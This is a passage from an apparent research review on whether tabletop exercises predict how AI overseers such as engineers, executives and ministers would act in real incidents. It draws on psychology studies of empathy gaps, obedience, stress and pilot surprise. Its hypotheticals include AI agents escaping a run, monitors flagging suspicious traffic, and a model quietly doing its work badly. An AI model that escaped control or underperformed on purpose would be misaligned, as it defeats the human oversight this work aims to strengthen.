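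The second experiment bears directly on tabletop exercises. Nordgren tells of a hike in Italy on which the group brought too little water. Nordgren blamed the empathy gap, because people who aren't thirsty can't appreciate thirst, but a colleague replied that nobody had thought about water. If the colleague's explanation is generally right, a facilitator could fix the problem by saying "remember that you'll be exhausted". To test this, the researchers asked some fresh students to judge the story as if they were tired, and asked some tired students not to let their tiredness affect their answers. These instructions made no detectable difference. Fresh students still rated fatigue at about 4.1 and tired ones at 5.1.

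The students were explaining a stranger's poor studying, not predicting their own decisions, so the study doesn't prove that reminders are useless in an exercise. But we shouldn't be very confident that an inject saying it's three in the morning and everyone is exhausted will help participants predict what they would do in that state.

In the third experiment, 40 students did a memory test with one arm in ice water. Ten minutes later the researchers told them, falsely, that they had recalled only 30% of the digits, and asked them why. Half answered with the arm back in ice water and half with it in room-temperature water. The room-temperature group blamed the cold less (4.4 against 5.4) and their own discipline or ability more, even though their pain had ended only minutes before.

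The cold did hurt performance. Students in ice water remembered about 5.5 digits in the right order, and a separate group in comfortable water remembered 6.4. But this doesn't establish which explanation was more accurate, since the score participants were explaining was made up. *Thinking About Feeling* concedes that people in pain may have blamed the pain too much, which is a serious limit. The experiments show that explanations shift with the explainer's state, but not that the calm explanation is wrong.

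The risk still matters for an AI company. Suppose the engineer lets the run continue, and it later emerges that the agents were escaping. A rested review panel may conclude that the engineer lacked discipline and recommend more training, when in fact the engineer was too tired to judge the fifth alert of the week. The engineer may agree with the panel. If the company bases its next exercise on the panel's report, that exercise will again leave out tiredness.

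### The size of the error

In 2003 Loewenstein and the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin turned the idea into a formula. They called the error projection bias, because people project their present feelings onto their future selves. For any outcome,

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility is how good or bad the outcome is for the person, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 0, people predict their future feelings perfectly, and when it is 1, they assume they will feel exactly as they do now. In between, they expect their feelings to change but underestimate how much.

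Here is the engineer's choice with invented numbers. Stopping the run has a benefit of 6, whatever the engineer's state. The downside depends partly on feeling, because it includes the awkwardness of ruining another team's work and the dread of being wrong again. It feels like 2 in the calm exercise and will feel like 10 under pressure. If α is 0.6, the engineer predicts a downside of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. That is less than 6, so the engineer sincerely says they expect to stop the run. On the night, the downside is 10, which is more than 6, so the engineer doesn't stop it.

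So the engineer can give a false forecast without boasting or hiding anything. The bias doesn't always change the outcome, though. If milder pressure raised the cost only to 5, the engineer would have predicted 3.2 but would still stop the run as promised.

The formula also implies that an exercise could improve the forecast without being as unpleasant as the incident. With the numbers above, the engineer foresees the failure once stopping feels like more than about 3.3 during the exercise, compared with 10 in the real incident. The horror film had a similar effect on the dancers. But it may matter which feeling the exercise produces. *Thinking About Feeling* reports that hungry people became more forgiving of greedy eating but not of behaviour driven by other urges, whereas Van Boven and colleagues found that unrelated fear and anger changed people's predictions of what they would do in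 embarrassing situations. The experiments asked for different judgments, so both findings could hold, but we can't yet assume that every kind of stress would improve the forecast.

In the performance experiments, students with a real offer to dance for money asked for between 1.7 and 3.8 times as much as students who only imagined the offer. If the price a student asks reflects discomfort, these ratios give a rough idea of how much people underestimate it. The invented engineer underestimates discomfort by a factor of 1.9, which is within that range. But no one has measured α, or any of the other numbers, for people who oversee AI. Without measurements, anyone can choose values after an incident that explain whatever happened.

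The bias can also make people underestimate how readily they will act. Suppose a calm minister in an exercise thinks that shutting down a large data centre would cost 5 and bring a benefit that feels like 1. During a frightening attack, the same benefit will feel like 9. With α at 0.6, the minister predicts a benefit of 4.2 and expects to hold back, but orders the shutdown when the attack comes. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, a brain-imaging paper, uses similar reasoning to predict that people will pay more to avoid eating disgusting food when they really face eating it than when they only imagine it.

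A decision that surprises the person who makes it may still be a good one. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* reports a link between hunger and advantageous decisions, contrary to the usual view that strong drives make people choose badly. The frightened minister may be right to shut the data centre down, even after choosing differently in the exercise. The exercise's failure to predict the shutdown doesn't by itself show which decision was better.

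### How much of this applies to overseers

Craving and physical pain have little to do with overseeing AI. Tiredness is relevant, at least on the night shift, but Nordgren and colleagues studied how people explain tired behaviour, not how well they predict their own. Embarrassment is probably the closest match to what the engineer would feel. Stopping a run over what may be a fifth false alarm means facing a team that has lost two days of work, and phoning a manager at three in the morning is uncomfortable too. Van Boven and colleagues cite earlier research in which social anxiety stopped people from asking for help and giving critical feedback at work.

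The percentages don't carry over to the engineer, though, because a student who refused to dance lost $2 and let nobody down, while the engineer has a duty to act and failing to act could be a disaster. In the formula, stopping the run is worth far more than $2, so its unpleasantness would have to rise much more to prevent it. Training may also change how an engineer responds to stress, which experiments with untrained students can't show.

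Alternatively, the engineer may not feel anything very strongly. Loewenstein says that people handle weak feelings reasonably well. After four false alarms, the most likely reaction to a fifth alert may be boredom, and an engineer who lets the run continue because the last four were false is reasoning from experience in an ordinary way. The calm forecast would still be wrong, but the cause would be that the exercise left out the false alarms, which the organisers could add without frightening anyone.

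The case for an empathy gap looks stronger for company leaders and ministers, even though a meeting-room exercise resembles their work more closely. An executive who withdraws a popular model has to admit a mistake to millions of customers, which is much worse than miming in front of classmates. A minister in an exercise like Robot Insurgency considers 26 imaginary deaths, but in a real attack people would have died and more might be at risk. Fear and anger could last for days and affect many decisions. This is an inference from what these jobs involve, since the experiments didn't include executives or ministers.

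If overseers have this blind spot, it will affect their precautions as well as their forecasts. In Loewenstein's example, someone who underestimates how hard it will be to get up leaves the alarm clock by the bed instead of putting it on the far side of the room. In an experiment from *Thinking About Feeling*, people chose a snack and could earn money by not eating it for a week. Hungry people tended to pick a snack they liked less and were more likely to earn the money, while people who had just eaten generally picked their favourite.

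An AI company could have its own version of the distant alarm clock, such as a system that automatically pauses a run when two monitors flag it and requires someone to give a reason for restarting it. The people deciding whether to build one will usually be calm. If they have just finished an exercise in which everyone said they would stop the run, they may well think they don't need it.

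## Do people act as they say they would when the costs are real?

When the engineer stops a suspicious run in a real incident, another team loses two days of work, and a manager may ask why. Psychologists have compared what people say they would do with what they do under pressure from an authority or the people around them, or when their own money is at stake. Usually far more people say they would refuse or object than actually do. But sometimes people err in the other direction, and their answers still help predict what they will do.

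### Refusing and reporting

AI staff who see something dangerous or dishonest are supposed to refuse to take part, report it, or both. In a Dutch experiment from 2012, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange gave students both options. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes that experiment and a larger Italian version.

An experimenter asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting classmates for a study of sensory deprivation. He made it clear that the study was risky and that he meant to hide the risks. The university's research committee had left forms in the room, and students who thought the study broke its ethical rules could tick a box on a form and put it in a mailbox. A student could write the message, refuse, or report the experimenter.

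The researchers observed 149 students in this situation, and asked another 138 to predict what they would do in it.

| Response | Students who said they would do it | Students who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Students overestimated their willingness to report much more than their willingness to refuse. About seven times as many said they would report as did so, although reporting only required ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. Among the students who faced the request, those who obeyed, refused or reported didn't differ measurably in personality, so a personality questionnaire wouldn't have helped identify who would report.

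Different students made the predictions and faced the request, so the experiment shows that the group's forecast was badly wrong, but not whether the students who said they would report were more likely to do so. The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo concede that the question "What would you do?" may itself hint that something is wrong and calls for an unusual response. The students in the laboratory weren't asked that question and had to notice for themselves that they faced an ethical choice, while a man in charge waited for them to start typing.

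A tabletop exercise gives the same hint, because the engineer knows that the organisers wouldn't have called a meeting about suspicious traffic if the right answer were to ignore it.

### What the people around you do

The Italian version used 600 students at the University of Palermo, 100 in each of six groups. This time the experimenter said that people in his last study had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours, and that he had refused to let some of them leave. He said the next study would last 72 hours and that he cared more about his career than about anyone's safety.

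Of the students who only read about the situation, 86% said they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced it in the laboratory did. None of those who complied softened the message or added a warning. Refusing wouldn't have cost them money, because the experimenter had already paid them €4 and they had signed a form saying they could leave without losing it.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo then varied the situation. When two actors posing as fellow students objected aloud and refused to write, 76% of the real participants refused too. But when participants only heard from the experimenter and read on the screen that the previous student had refused, 26% refused, which isn't distinguishable from the original 21%. Some students said afterwards that they would have written the message if the two actors hadn't opposed it.

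Knowing that someone else had refused had little effect on the Palermo students, which is a problem for anyone relying on agreement in a tabletop exercise. In the afternoon meeting, the engineer hears colleagues say they would stop the run, much as the students heard the actors object. At ten to three in the morning, the engineer remembers what those colleagues said, but they are asleep. The comparison may be too gloomy, because the engineer knows these colleagues and the head of safety was at the meeting, whereas the students had never met the person who refused before them.

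Two other variations also raised the number of refusals. In one, students first met a professor who asked them to testify falsely against a colleague. Nearly everyone refused, and 42% of those who did then refused the experimenter too. In the other, the experimenter said that anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend several long meetings, and 59% refused. One student thought the research was valuable but didn't want to go to the meetings. People can evidently do the right thing just to avoid inconvenience, and an exercise that records only their principles wouldn't show this.

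### Objecting to someone with power over you

The Palermo students had nothing to gain from the experimenter, but the women in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (Woodzicka and LaFrance, 2001) thought they were applying for a job.

The researchers asked 197 women to imagine an interview in which a man in his early thirties asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers told them to write how they would react, not how they should. Even so, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, 16% said they would walk out, and 6% said they would report him.

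In the second study, 25 women heard these questions in what they believed was a real interview for a research assistant's post. All of them answered every question, and none left or reported the interviewer. The group was small, but if one in five women would refuse to answer in such an interview, the chance of seeing no refusals among 25 would be less than 1 in 200. The women who imagined the interview weren't applying for a job, which may explain much of the gap, and participants in a tabletop exercise aren't risking anything either.

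Just over a third of the women in the real interview asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions. An exercise that offers only two choices, stopping the run or ignoring the alert, could miss this kind of response. The engineer may instead send the other team a friendly message asking whether the traffic is expected, and wait until morning for the reply. Waiting is a sensible way to handle a bad interview question, but it's a poor response to agents that may be escaping, because they would keep running in the meantime.

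The women also mispredicted their feelings, as research on the hot-cold empathy gap would suggest. In the imagined interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% to be afraid, but in the real one, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. Women who were more afraid objected less (a correlation of −0.40), while anger made no measurable difference.

But people can also stay silent because they feel less than they expected. York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* describes a 2009 study by the psychologist Kerry Kawakami and colleagues. People predicted that they would be very upset by a racist act and would do something about it, but those who witnessed one often responded with indifference. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out that the researchers never asked the witnesses to confront the person responsible,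 so the study is weaker evidence about speaking up. Still, it fits the possibility that a fifth alert would bore the engineer more than frighten them.

### Other people's pain and one's own money

A company leader deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model weighs the company's income, and perhaps their own, against harm to strangers. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested a small version of this conflict.

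Each participant received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to reduce an electric shock to another person. Spending the full £1 cancelled the shock, and spending nothing gave the other person the strongest one. Participants could keep any money they didn't spend, and a random draw would multiply it by up to ten. They had met the other person, who was secretly working with the researchers, and had felt a mild shock themselves. After each decision they saw a video of the person's hand reacting. The videos showed real shocks but were recorded earlier.

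Of the 26 people who only read a short description and imagined their choice, 7% said they would keep any of the money. The average across the group was £1.53. All 20 people who made the choice for real kept some, and the average was £12.52. The researchers had also asked 88 others whether people would do more harm with real or imaginary stakes, and 74% wrongly expected less harm when the stakes were real.

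FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more imaginary versions. One gave people a fuller written description, and another took them through all 20 rounds on a computer. The last also had them meet the other person and feel the sample shock, but they knew that the money and later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each version, and in the last they kept about as much as people with real money.

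This result is encouraging for anyone designing an exercise, because the last version had no real stakes. People's predictions were apparently wrong mostly because the written story left out so much of the situation. Going through the rounds helped, perhaps because keeping 60p twenty times feels less selfish than keeping £12 once. Oddly, meeting the victim and feeling the shock made people keep more, perhaps because the mild sample shock persuaded them that the shocks weren't so bad. Only 15 people did the last version, though, so a moderate difference from the real task could have gone unnoticed.

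An executive in a tabletop exercise normally gets something closer to the short description. They hear that a model is causing harm and say they would withdraw it. In a real incident, the executive may face that decision every morning for a week, and each time they can wait another day for better evidence at a fairly small additional risk. Nobody in the exercise has to say how many days they would wait.

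### When people act better than they said

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018), people chose the less harmful option more often when the choice seemed real than when they were asked what they would do. Students at Ghent University saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The students didn't know that no mouse would be shocked.

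Of the 83 students who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the shock with the five mice, but 16% of the 192 who faced it did so. Those who faced the choice were more willing to cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one than those who imagined it. The engineer's choice has the same structure, since stopping the run does certain damage to one team and may prevent something much worse. On this evidence, an exercise could understate how willing people are to act.

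There is some reason not to put much weight on the mouse experiment alone, since the students were on average 55% sure that no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford also point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made comparisons of this kind earlier. In one, the harm was lost meals instead of shocks, and the difference went the other way. Whether people become more willing to intervene when a dilemma is real may depend on who gets hurt and how.

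Refusing an authority isn't always rare either. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, military officer cadets received repeated orders to send shocks to someone else. Every cadet refused at least once, and roughly two thirds refused in at least a tenth of the trials. Civilians in earlier research refused somewhat more. The cadets hadn't predicted their conduct beforehand, so the study doesn't test the accuracy of forecasts. But it does make the Palermo figure of 21% seem less likely to hold generally, because those students had one chance to refuse, while the cadets had dozens.

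A regulator therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed percentage from what people say they would do. They would first need to know whether the real situation makes the action harder, as the job interview did, or makes its purpose more vivid, as the cage of five mice may have done.

### How much a statement is worth

Most of these studies compare groups. To find out whether a particular person's statement predicts what that person will do, researchers have to record what people say they would do and then observe how the same people act.

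One or two weeks before they faced the real mice, the students in Bostyn et al. judged ten written dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Their judgments didn't predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how uncomfortable and doubtful they felt about their decision. Only about 30 students didn't press it, leaving the shock directed at the five mice, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship between the judgments and the choice.

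A larger experiment did find a link between what people said they would do and what they did. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose between letting two volunteers receive a real, painful shock and giving it to a third. According to the paper's summary, answers to written dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

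Participants then had to choose again, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not help predict the second. If a choice made minutes earlier can be such a poor guide, it's unreasonable to expect much more from what someone said in a meeting three months ago. An engineer who halted one team's run last week may well hesitate to halt the same team's run again.

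Research on everyday intentions is more favourable. Psychologists use the term "intention-behaviour gap" for the difference between what people sincerely intend and what they do. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering 422 studies in all. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53. In the studies that allowed a finer breakdown, about half the people who intended to act didn't, while very few people acted without intending to.

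The same pattern appeared among students who agreed or declined to tell a joke in class. None of those who declined went on to tell one. If the pattern holds for overseers, an engineer who says "I'd probably let it run" is more likely to do as they say than one who says "I'd stop it".

Intentions also seem to cause some of the behaviour they predict. In 2006, Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed about half as much as intentions did. An exercise that leaves staff more determined to stop dangerous runs may therefore do some good, though less than their determination suggests. Much of this research concerns matters such as physical exercise and health checks, where people face no pressure from a boss to act against their intentions.

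### What employers have learned from scenarios

Employers use answers about invented situations to hire people, so they have a practical reason to find out whether those answers predict behaviour. In a situational judgement test, candidates read about a problem at work and choose or rank possible responses. In an assessment centre, they carry out simulated tasks while assessors watch. A candidate for a medical post might read about an angry patient in the test and talk to an actor playing one in the assessment centre.

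Lievens and Patterson (2011), in *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations*, compared a written knowledge test with a low-fidelity simulation in 196 doctors who had applied for advanced training. Scores on both predicted how well the doctors later did their jobs. Adding the simulation scores to the test scores improved the prediction, but only by a few percentage points of the variation in performance, according to *Can we get away with using lo-fi assessment to recruit advanced positions?* (2011), a blog summary of the research. The improvement came mainly from qualities such as empathy.

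Simulations may have a larger advantage in long-term prediction. *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests* reports that an assessment centre helped predict career success six years later, even after the researchers accounted for general mental ability and situational judgement tests.

So written answers about imaginary problems have some predictive value, even when candidates want to impress, but the correlations are usually modest. When Paul Sackett and colleagues reassessed decades of hiring research in 2022, they estimated correlations with job performance of 0.26 for situational judgement tests and 0.29 for assessment centres.

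Suppose 50 of 100 engineers say they would stop the run, and 50 of the 100 do stop it when the alert comes. With a correlation of 0.26, 63% of those who said "stop" would stop, compared with 37% of those who said "continue". A manager who relied on their answers would predict about 63 engineers' actions correctly, compared with an expected 50 from tossing a coin. With Sheeran's correlation of 0.53, the manager would be right about roughly 76.

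This is useful for choosing a night-shift team, where small improvements add up across many people, but it's a weak basis for trusting one engineer with the only off switch.

Even these figures are too optimistic for a typical tabletop exercise, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the Dutch experiment, 96% of students predicted that they wouldn't write the message, and 23% of those who faced the request didn't write it. If these had been the same people, and everyone who refused had predicted it, the correlation between prediction and behavior would have been only about 0.11. In that best possible case, someone who predicted that they wouldn't write the message would have had a 24% chance of being right.

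The hiring research also differs from the engineer's case because supervisors rate a doctor on months of work, in which good and bad days average out, while the engineer makes one choice on one night. Those ratings are noisy, too. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* cites a breakdown in which only about 30% of the variation in ratings came from the people being rated, and about as much came from who did the rating. The tests might therefore predict true performance better than the raw correlations suggest, though the commentary warns against assuming so.

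Candidates score well on a situational judgement test mostly by knowing a good response. Lievens and Patterson found that doctors' medical knowledge improved their job performance through the judgement that the test measured. Engineers who oversee AI also need to know what to do, and a tabletop exercise could probably identify one who doesn't understand an alert. It is much less likely to identify one who understands the alert but doesn't want to wake a manager.

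### Which oversight decisions are similar?

Reporting one's employer is the closest match to the Dutch experiment, but whistleblowers often suffer harassment and some lose their jobs, while the students risked only an awkward moment with a stranger. On the other hand, an employee at an AI company may have weeks to think, a lawyer to consult and colleagues who share the concern, while the students had minutes. No available study settles which difference matters more. Still, a promise to report should be among the statements trusted least, because the students so often failed to report when they risked so little.

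It is harder to say how far the Palermo results apply to an engineer deciding whether to halt a colleague's run. If company policy clearly tells the engineer to stop when in doubt, obeying it is also the safe choice, and the results are less worrying. If the head of the research team is on the phone insisting that the traffic is harmless, the engineer's position is much closer to that of the student facing the experimenter. An exercise could include that phone call, but in many real incidents the engineer feels pressure without one, because they already know who will be angry.

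Company leaders face the same conflict between gain and harm as the participants in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, but in a different setting. Executives must also consider their board, lawyers and reputation, which may push them towards caution or towards delay. Ministers deciding whether to cut off a data centre face a choice more like the one between the cages, since doing nothing leaves the larger group at risk, and they may be readier to act than they said they would be.

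None of these experiments closely resembles a regulator's decision to act against a developer, which officials usually make together, over days or weeks, with legal advice. The experiments are more useful to a company planning its night shift. If 30 of its 40 engineers say they would stop a suspicious run, the company should plan for fewer than 30 and talk to the other ten before giving any of them the shift.

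## How do stress and time pressure change trained people's decisions?

Most of the people who misjudged whether they would dance, refuse or report had no training for the situation. The on-call engineer, security staff and many officials do have training for theirs. Under pressure, training helps a great deal when the emergency looks like the one people practised, but much less when they first have to work out what is happening, even for airline pilots, who rehearse emergencies regularly.

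### What stress does to attention and memory

*The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combines the results of experiments on acute stress, the effect of a single recent stressor. It covers three abilities that people use to plan and control what they do. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and update it. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch to a different rule or way of thinking. Inhibition is the ability to ignore distractions and hold back automatic responses.

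Stress impaired working memory and flexibility, but its effects on inhibition were mixed. Broadly, stressed people reacted more to whatever stood out but had more control over their actions.

The engineer needs working memory to keep track of the server's address and the causes of the last four alerts while reading a log. They also need flexibility to drop the assumption that the problem is another bad logging rule. Stress makes both harder. It may also make the engineer less likely to press a button on impulse, but that is little help when they need to press the stop button.

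Shields and colleagues discuss a theory that stress moves a person's limited attention towards the source of the stress. That would be useful if the engineer is worried about the agents, but it would draw their attention away from the agents if they are mainly worried about an angry colleague on the phone.

Stressed people also acted more out of habit and less with a goal in mind, according to work cited in another paper by Shields (2016). Stressed students solving problems on a computer tended to answer before considering all the options, and went through them less systematically, even though they had no time limit. A group that lists and discusses six possible responses in a calm exercise might therefore, under stress, take the second one that occurs to them.

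Nearly all of this research concerns brief stress, because exposing people to months of it would be very difficult and probably unethical. The findings therefore apply better to the engineer's night shift than to a minister's third week of a national crisis.

### Do people take more risks?

In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand published a meta-analysis of 32 datasets on decisions people made after being stressed in a laboratory. Stressed people made somewhat riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous choices. The average difference was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. In a randomly chosen pair of one stressed and one unstressed person, the stressed person would have the riskier score about 55% of the time. The effect appeared only in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy.

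Later results are mixed. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, people chose between a certain win and a gamble with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning, and they gambled less often after stress. The certain win took less thought, so stress may have pushed people towards the easier option, regardless of risk. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* describes conflicting studies on whether stress makes men bolder and women more cautious. Fear, as distinct from stress in general, tends to go with more caution.

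Stress doesn't seem to make people more impatient about money. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and found no consistent difference between stressed and unstressed people. This fits Loewenstein's view that strong feelings mostly make people impatient for relief from those feelings. For the engineer, relief might mean making the alert go away. The review doesn't show how stress affects preferences for rewards other than money.

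Short deadlines have similarly varied effects. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, 2024) analysed 213 results from 83 papers covering more than 65,000 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in the rest. Some of this variation arose because, under time pressure, people who had read a description of the risk were more cautious than those who had learned about it from experience.

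This matters for tabletop exercises because participants learn about the risk from a written scenario, while the engineer has also experienced four harmless alerts. A countdown clock in the meeting room might make participants more cautious than they would be at work. Belli's data don't come from AI overseers, so they are only a reason to test the idea. It's also unclear whether stopping the run or letting it continue counts as the risky choice.

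In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) examined the influence of defaults, the options that take effect if nobody chooses otherwise. Four experiments and a combined analysis of four pilot studies found that a default favouring the desired behaviour had more influence when people decided quickly. With more time, its advantage was trivial or absent. The effect appeared even when people didn't know that their time was limited.

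On most systems, a run continues until somebody stops it. Participants who have twenty minutes to discuss the alert may conclude that this default hardly matters, and for their own decisions they might be right. It could still matter to an engineer who has ninety seconds. If the system paused the run automatically, an engineer too rushed to decide would leave it paused, which is safer.

### Rigid groups and expert commanders

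In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make individuals, groups and organisations rigid. On their account, a threatened organisation takes in less information, and from fewer sources, while control moves up to a few senior people. The organisation then falls back on what it already does well.

In a real incident at an AI company, the chief executive might take over the response and hear about events through one vice-president. The engineer who has read the logs would no longer have much say. In a tabletop exercise, that engineer sits at the same table as the head of safety and can interrupt.

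Research on experts is more favourable to quick decisions. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. The commanders said they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a typical response and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they adjusted the plan or thought of another. Otherwise they gave the order. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

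*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects research on decisions made outside the laboratory. One chapter argues that classical decision theory, in which people weigh all their options, is the wrong standard for most human decisions. If so, an exercise that rewards participants for listing and comparing options may be training them in a method they won't use.

The commanders were recalling successful and unsuccessful decisions in calm interviews, and people don't always remember accurately what they thought under pressure. But the two views conflict less than they seem to, because Klein's commanders had mostly seen similar fires before, and Staw and colleagues expected rigidity to help when a threat resembles earlier ones. They expected it to do harm when conditions have changed and the familiar response no longer fits.

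In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, agreed that expert intuition should be trusted only when the situation has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A security analyst who looks at stolen passwords every day may well meet both conditions. The engineer probably doesn't, because attempts by agents to escape are much rarer than logging faults, their form can change with each new model, and an engineer who misses one may never find out.

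Recognition could even make the engineer's decision worse, because after four false alarms the pattern they know best is the false alarm.

### What happens when pilots are surprised

Airline pilots are a good test because they are experts, have practised specific procedures, and can safely face a realistic emergency in a simulator. In a 2013 study, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 Boeing 747 pilots through a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. Each emergency came in two forms, one familiar from training and one unexpected.

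All 18 pilots responded correctly to familiar versions of the emergencies, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways. Casner said that in ordinary drills "people know exactly what's coming and when". Geven added that such drills give pilots no practice in recognising the different forms an emergency can take.

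Casner and colleagues didn't report checking how surprised their pilots were, but Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They had 20 airline pilots recover from the same simulated stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and varied which came first. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose.

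The pilots had reviewed and practised the recovery in the same session. For the surprise version, the researchers told them they were moving on to a study of illusions in flight. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked each pilot to look away and rate how sick they felt.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
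| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Control the nose well enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer steps when surprised, and none followed more. They also took about twice as long to react (4.1 seconds instead of 2.0), though some of that delay must have come from looking away from the displays. All of them still recovered without coming close to safety limits.

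The surprised pilots reported no significant increase in anxiety, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both versions. Their main problem seems to have been that they were thinking about the wrong task. One said he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to switch. This differs from the hot-cold empathy gap because a person can lose time this way without feeling very frightened.

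Like a pilot who has been told about the stall, a participant in a tabletop exercise doesn't have to abandon the assumption that everything is normal. Many of the pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that full training might have made the pilots more resistant to surprise.

### Varied practice

Landman and colleagues (2018) then tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar small aircraft for about half an hour. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each problem several times. For the other ten, the researchers varied the failures, wind and timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

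All the pilots then took off from a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group added power when the controls stopped responding, which made the problem worse.

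During practice, the varied group had been slower to identify some of the failures. An instructor who judged the two programmes by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen the worse one. People who run AI exercises could make the same mistake if they take a quick, confident discussion as a sign of readiness.

The improvement did not clearly carry over to a separate test in which the speed indicator gave false readings, a problem neither group had practised. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the other group took 136, a difference that could be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aircraft behaves with unequal thrust, rather than how to handle surprises in general. The experiment was also small, and nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted because the test followed soon after the practice.

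This is a reason for AI companies to expect less from varied drills. Practising ten versions of a suspicious network connection might help an engineer handle an eleventh, but it may do little to prepare them for a model that quietly does its work badly.

### Fright and workload

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Startle is the jolt from something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang, while surprise is the mismatch between what people expect and what happens. In a simulator, 26 pilots flew eight short scenarios while listening to a series of numbers and pressing a button once for odd and twice for even. Their speed on this side task showed how much attention they had to spare.

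The pilots responded about 0.05 seconds more slowly for each additional point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for startle and differences between the scenarios. This doesn't contradict the stall experiment, which measured whether pilots dealt with the emergency itself.

The pilots' performance depended more on what they had to do in each scenario than on how startled they were. A lightning strike startled them most, but it slowed their answers by only 0.12 seconds compared with sitting on the runway, and the effect soon passed. An engine failure startled them less but slowed their answers by 0.46 seconds, and their accuracy on the number task fell by 30 percentage points. The load continued because they had to keep controlling the aircraft.

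An AI incident can create a similar load. After the first shock, the engineer may have to read logs, answer messages from three teams and write an update for a vice-president while deciding whether to stop the run. A frightening video at the start of an exercise would reproduce the shock but not this workload.

Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less. They were also older, and the data can't separate the effects of age and experience. Still, the result somewhat supports the idea that experience protects people, which is a problem for overseeing AI agents because the job is so new that few people have much experience of it.

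### When a machine gives the advice

Overseers rarely watch AI agents directly. They read alerts from automated monitors and may ask an AI assistant what an alert means. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to take a wrong action because the machine recommended it.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task with or without a computer that flagged events. The instruments were always correct, but the computer sometimes failed to flag an event. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of those events, and students with it to 59%.

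In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998, a computer message falsely warned airline pilots of an engine fire, while the other instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot who dealt with the warning shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire, the pilots sensibly said that such a message wouldn't be enough by itself to establish that there was a fire, so their answers were a poor guide to what they had done in the simulator.

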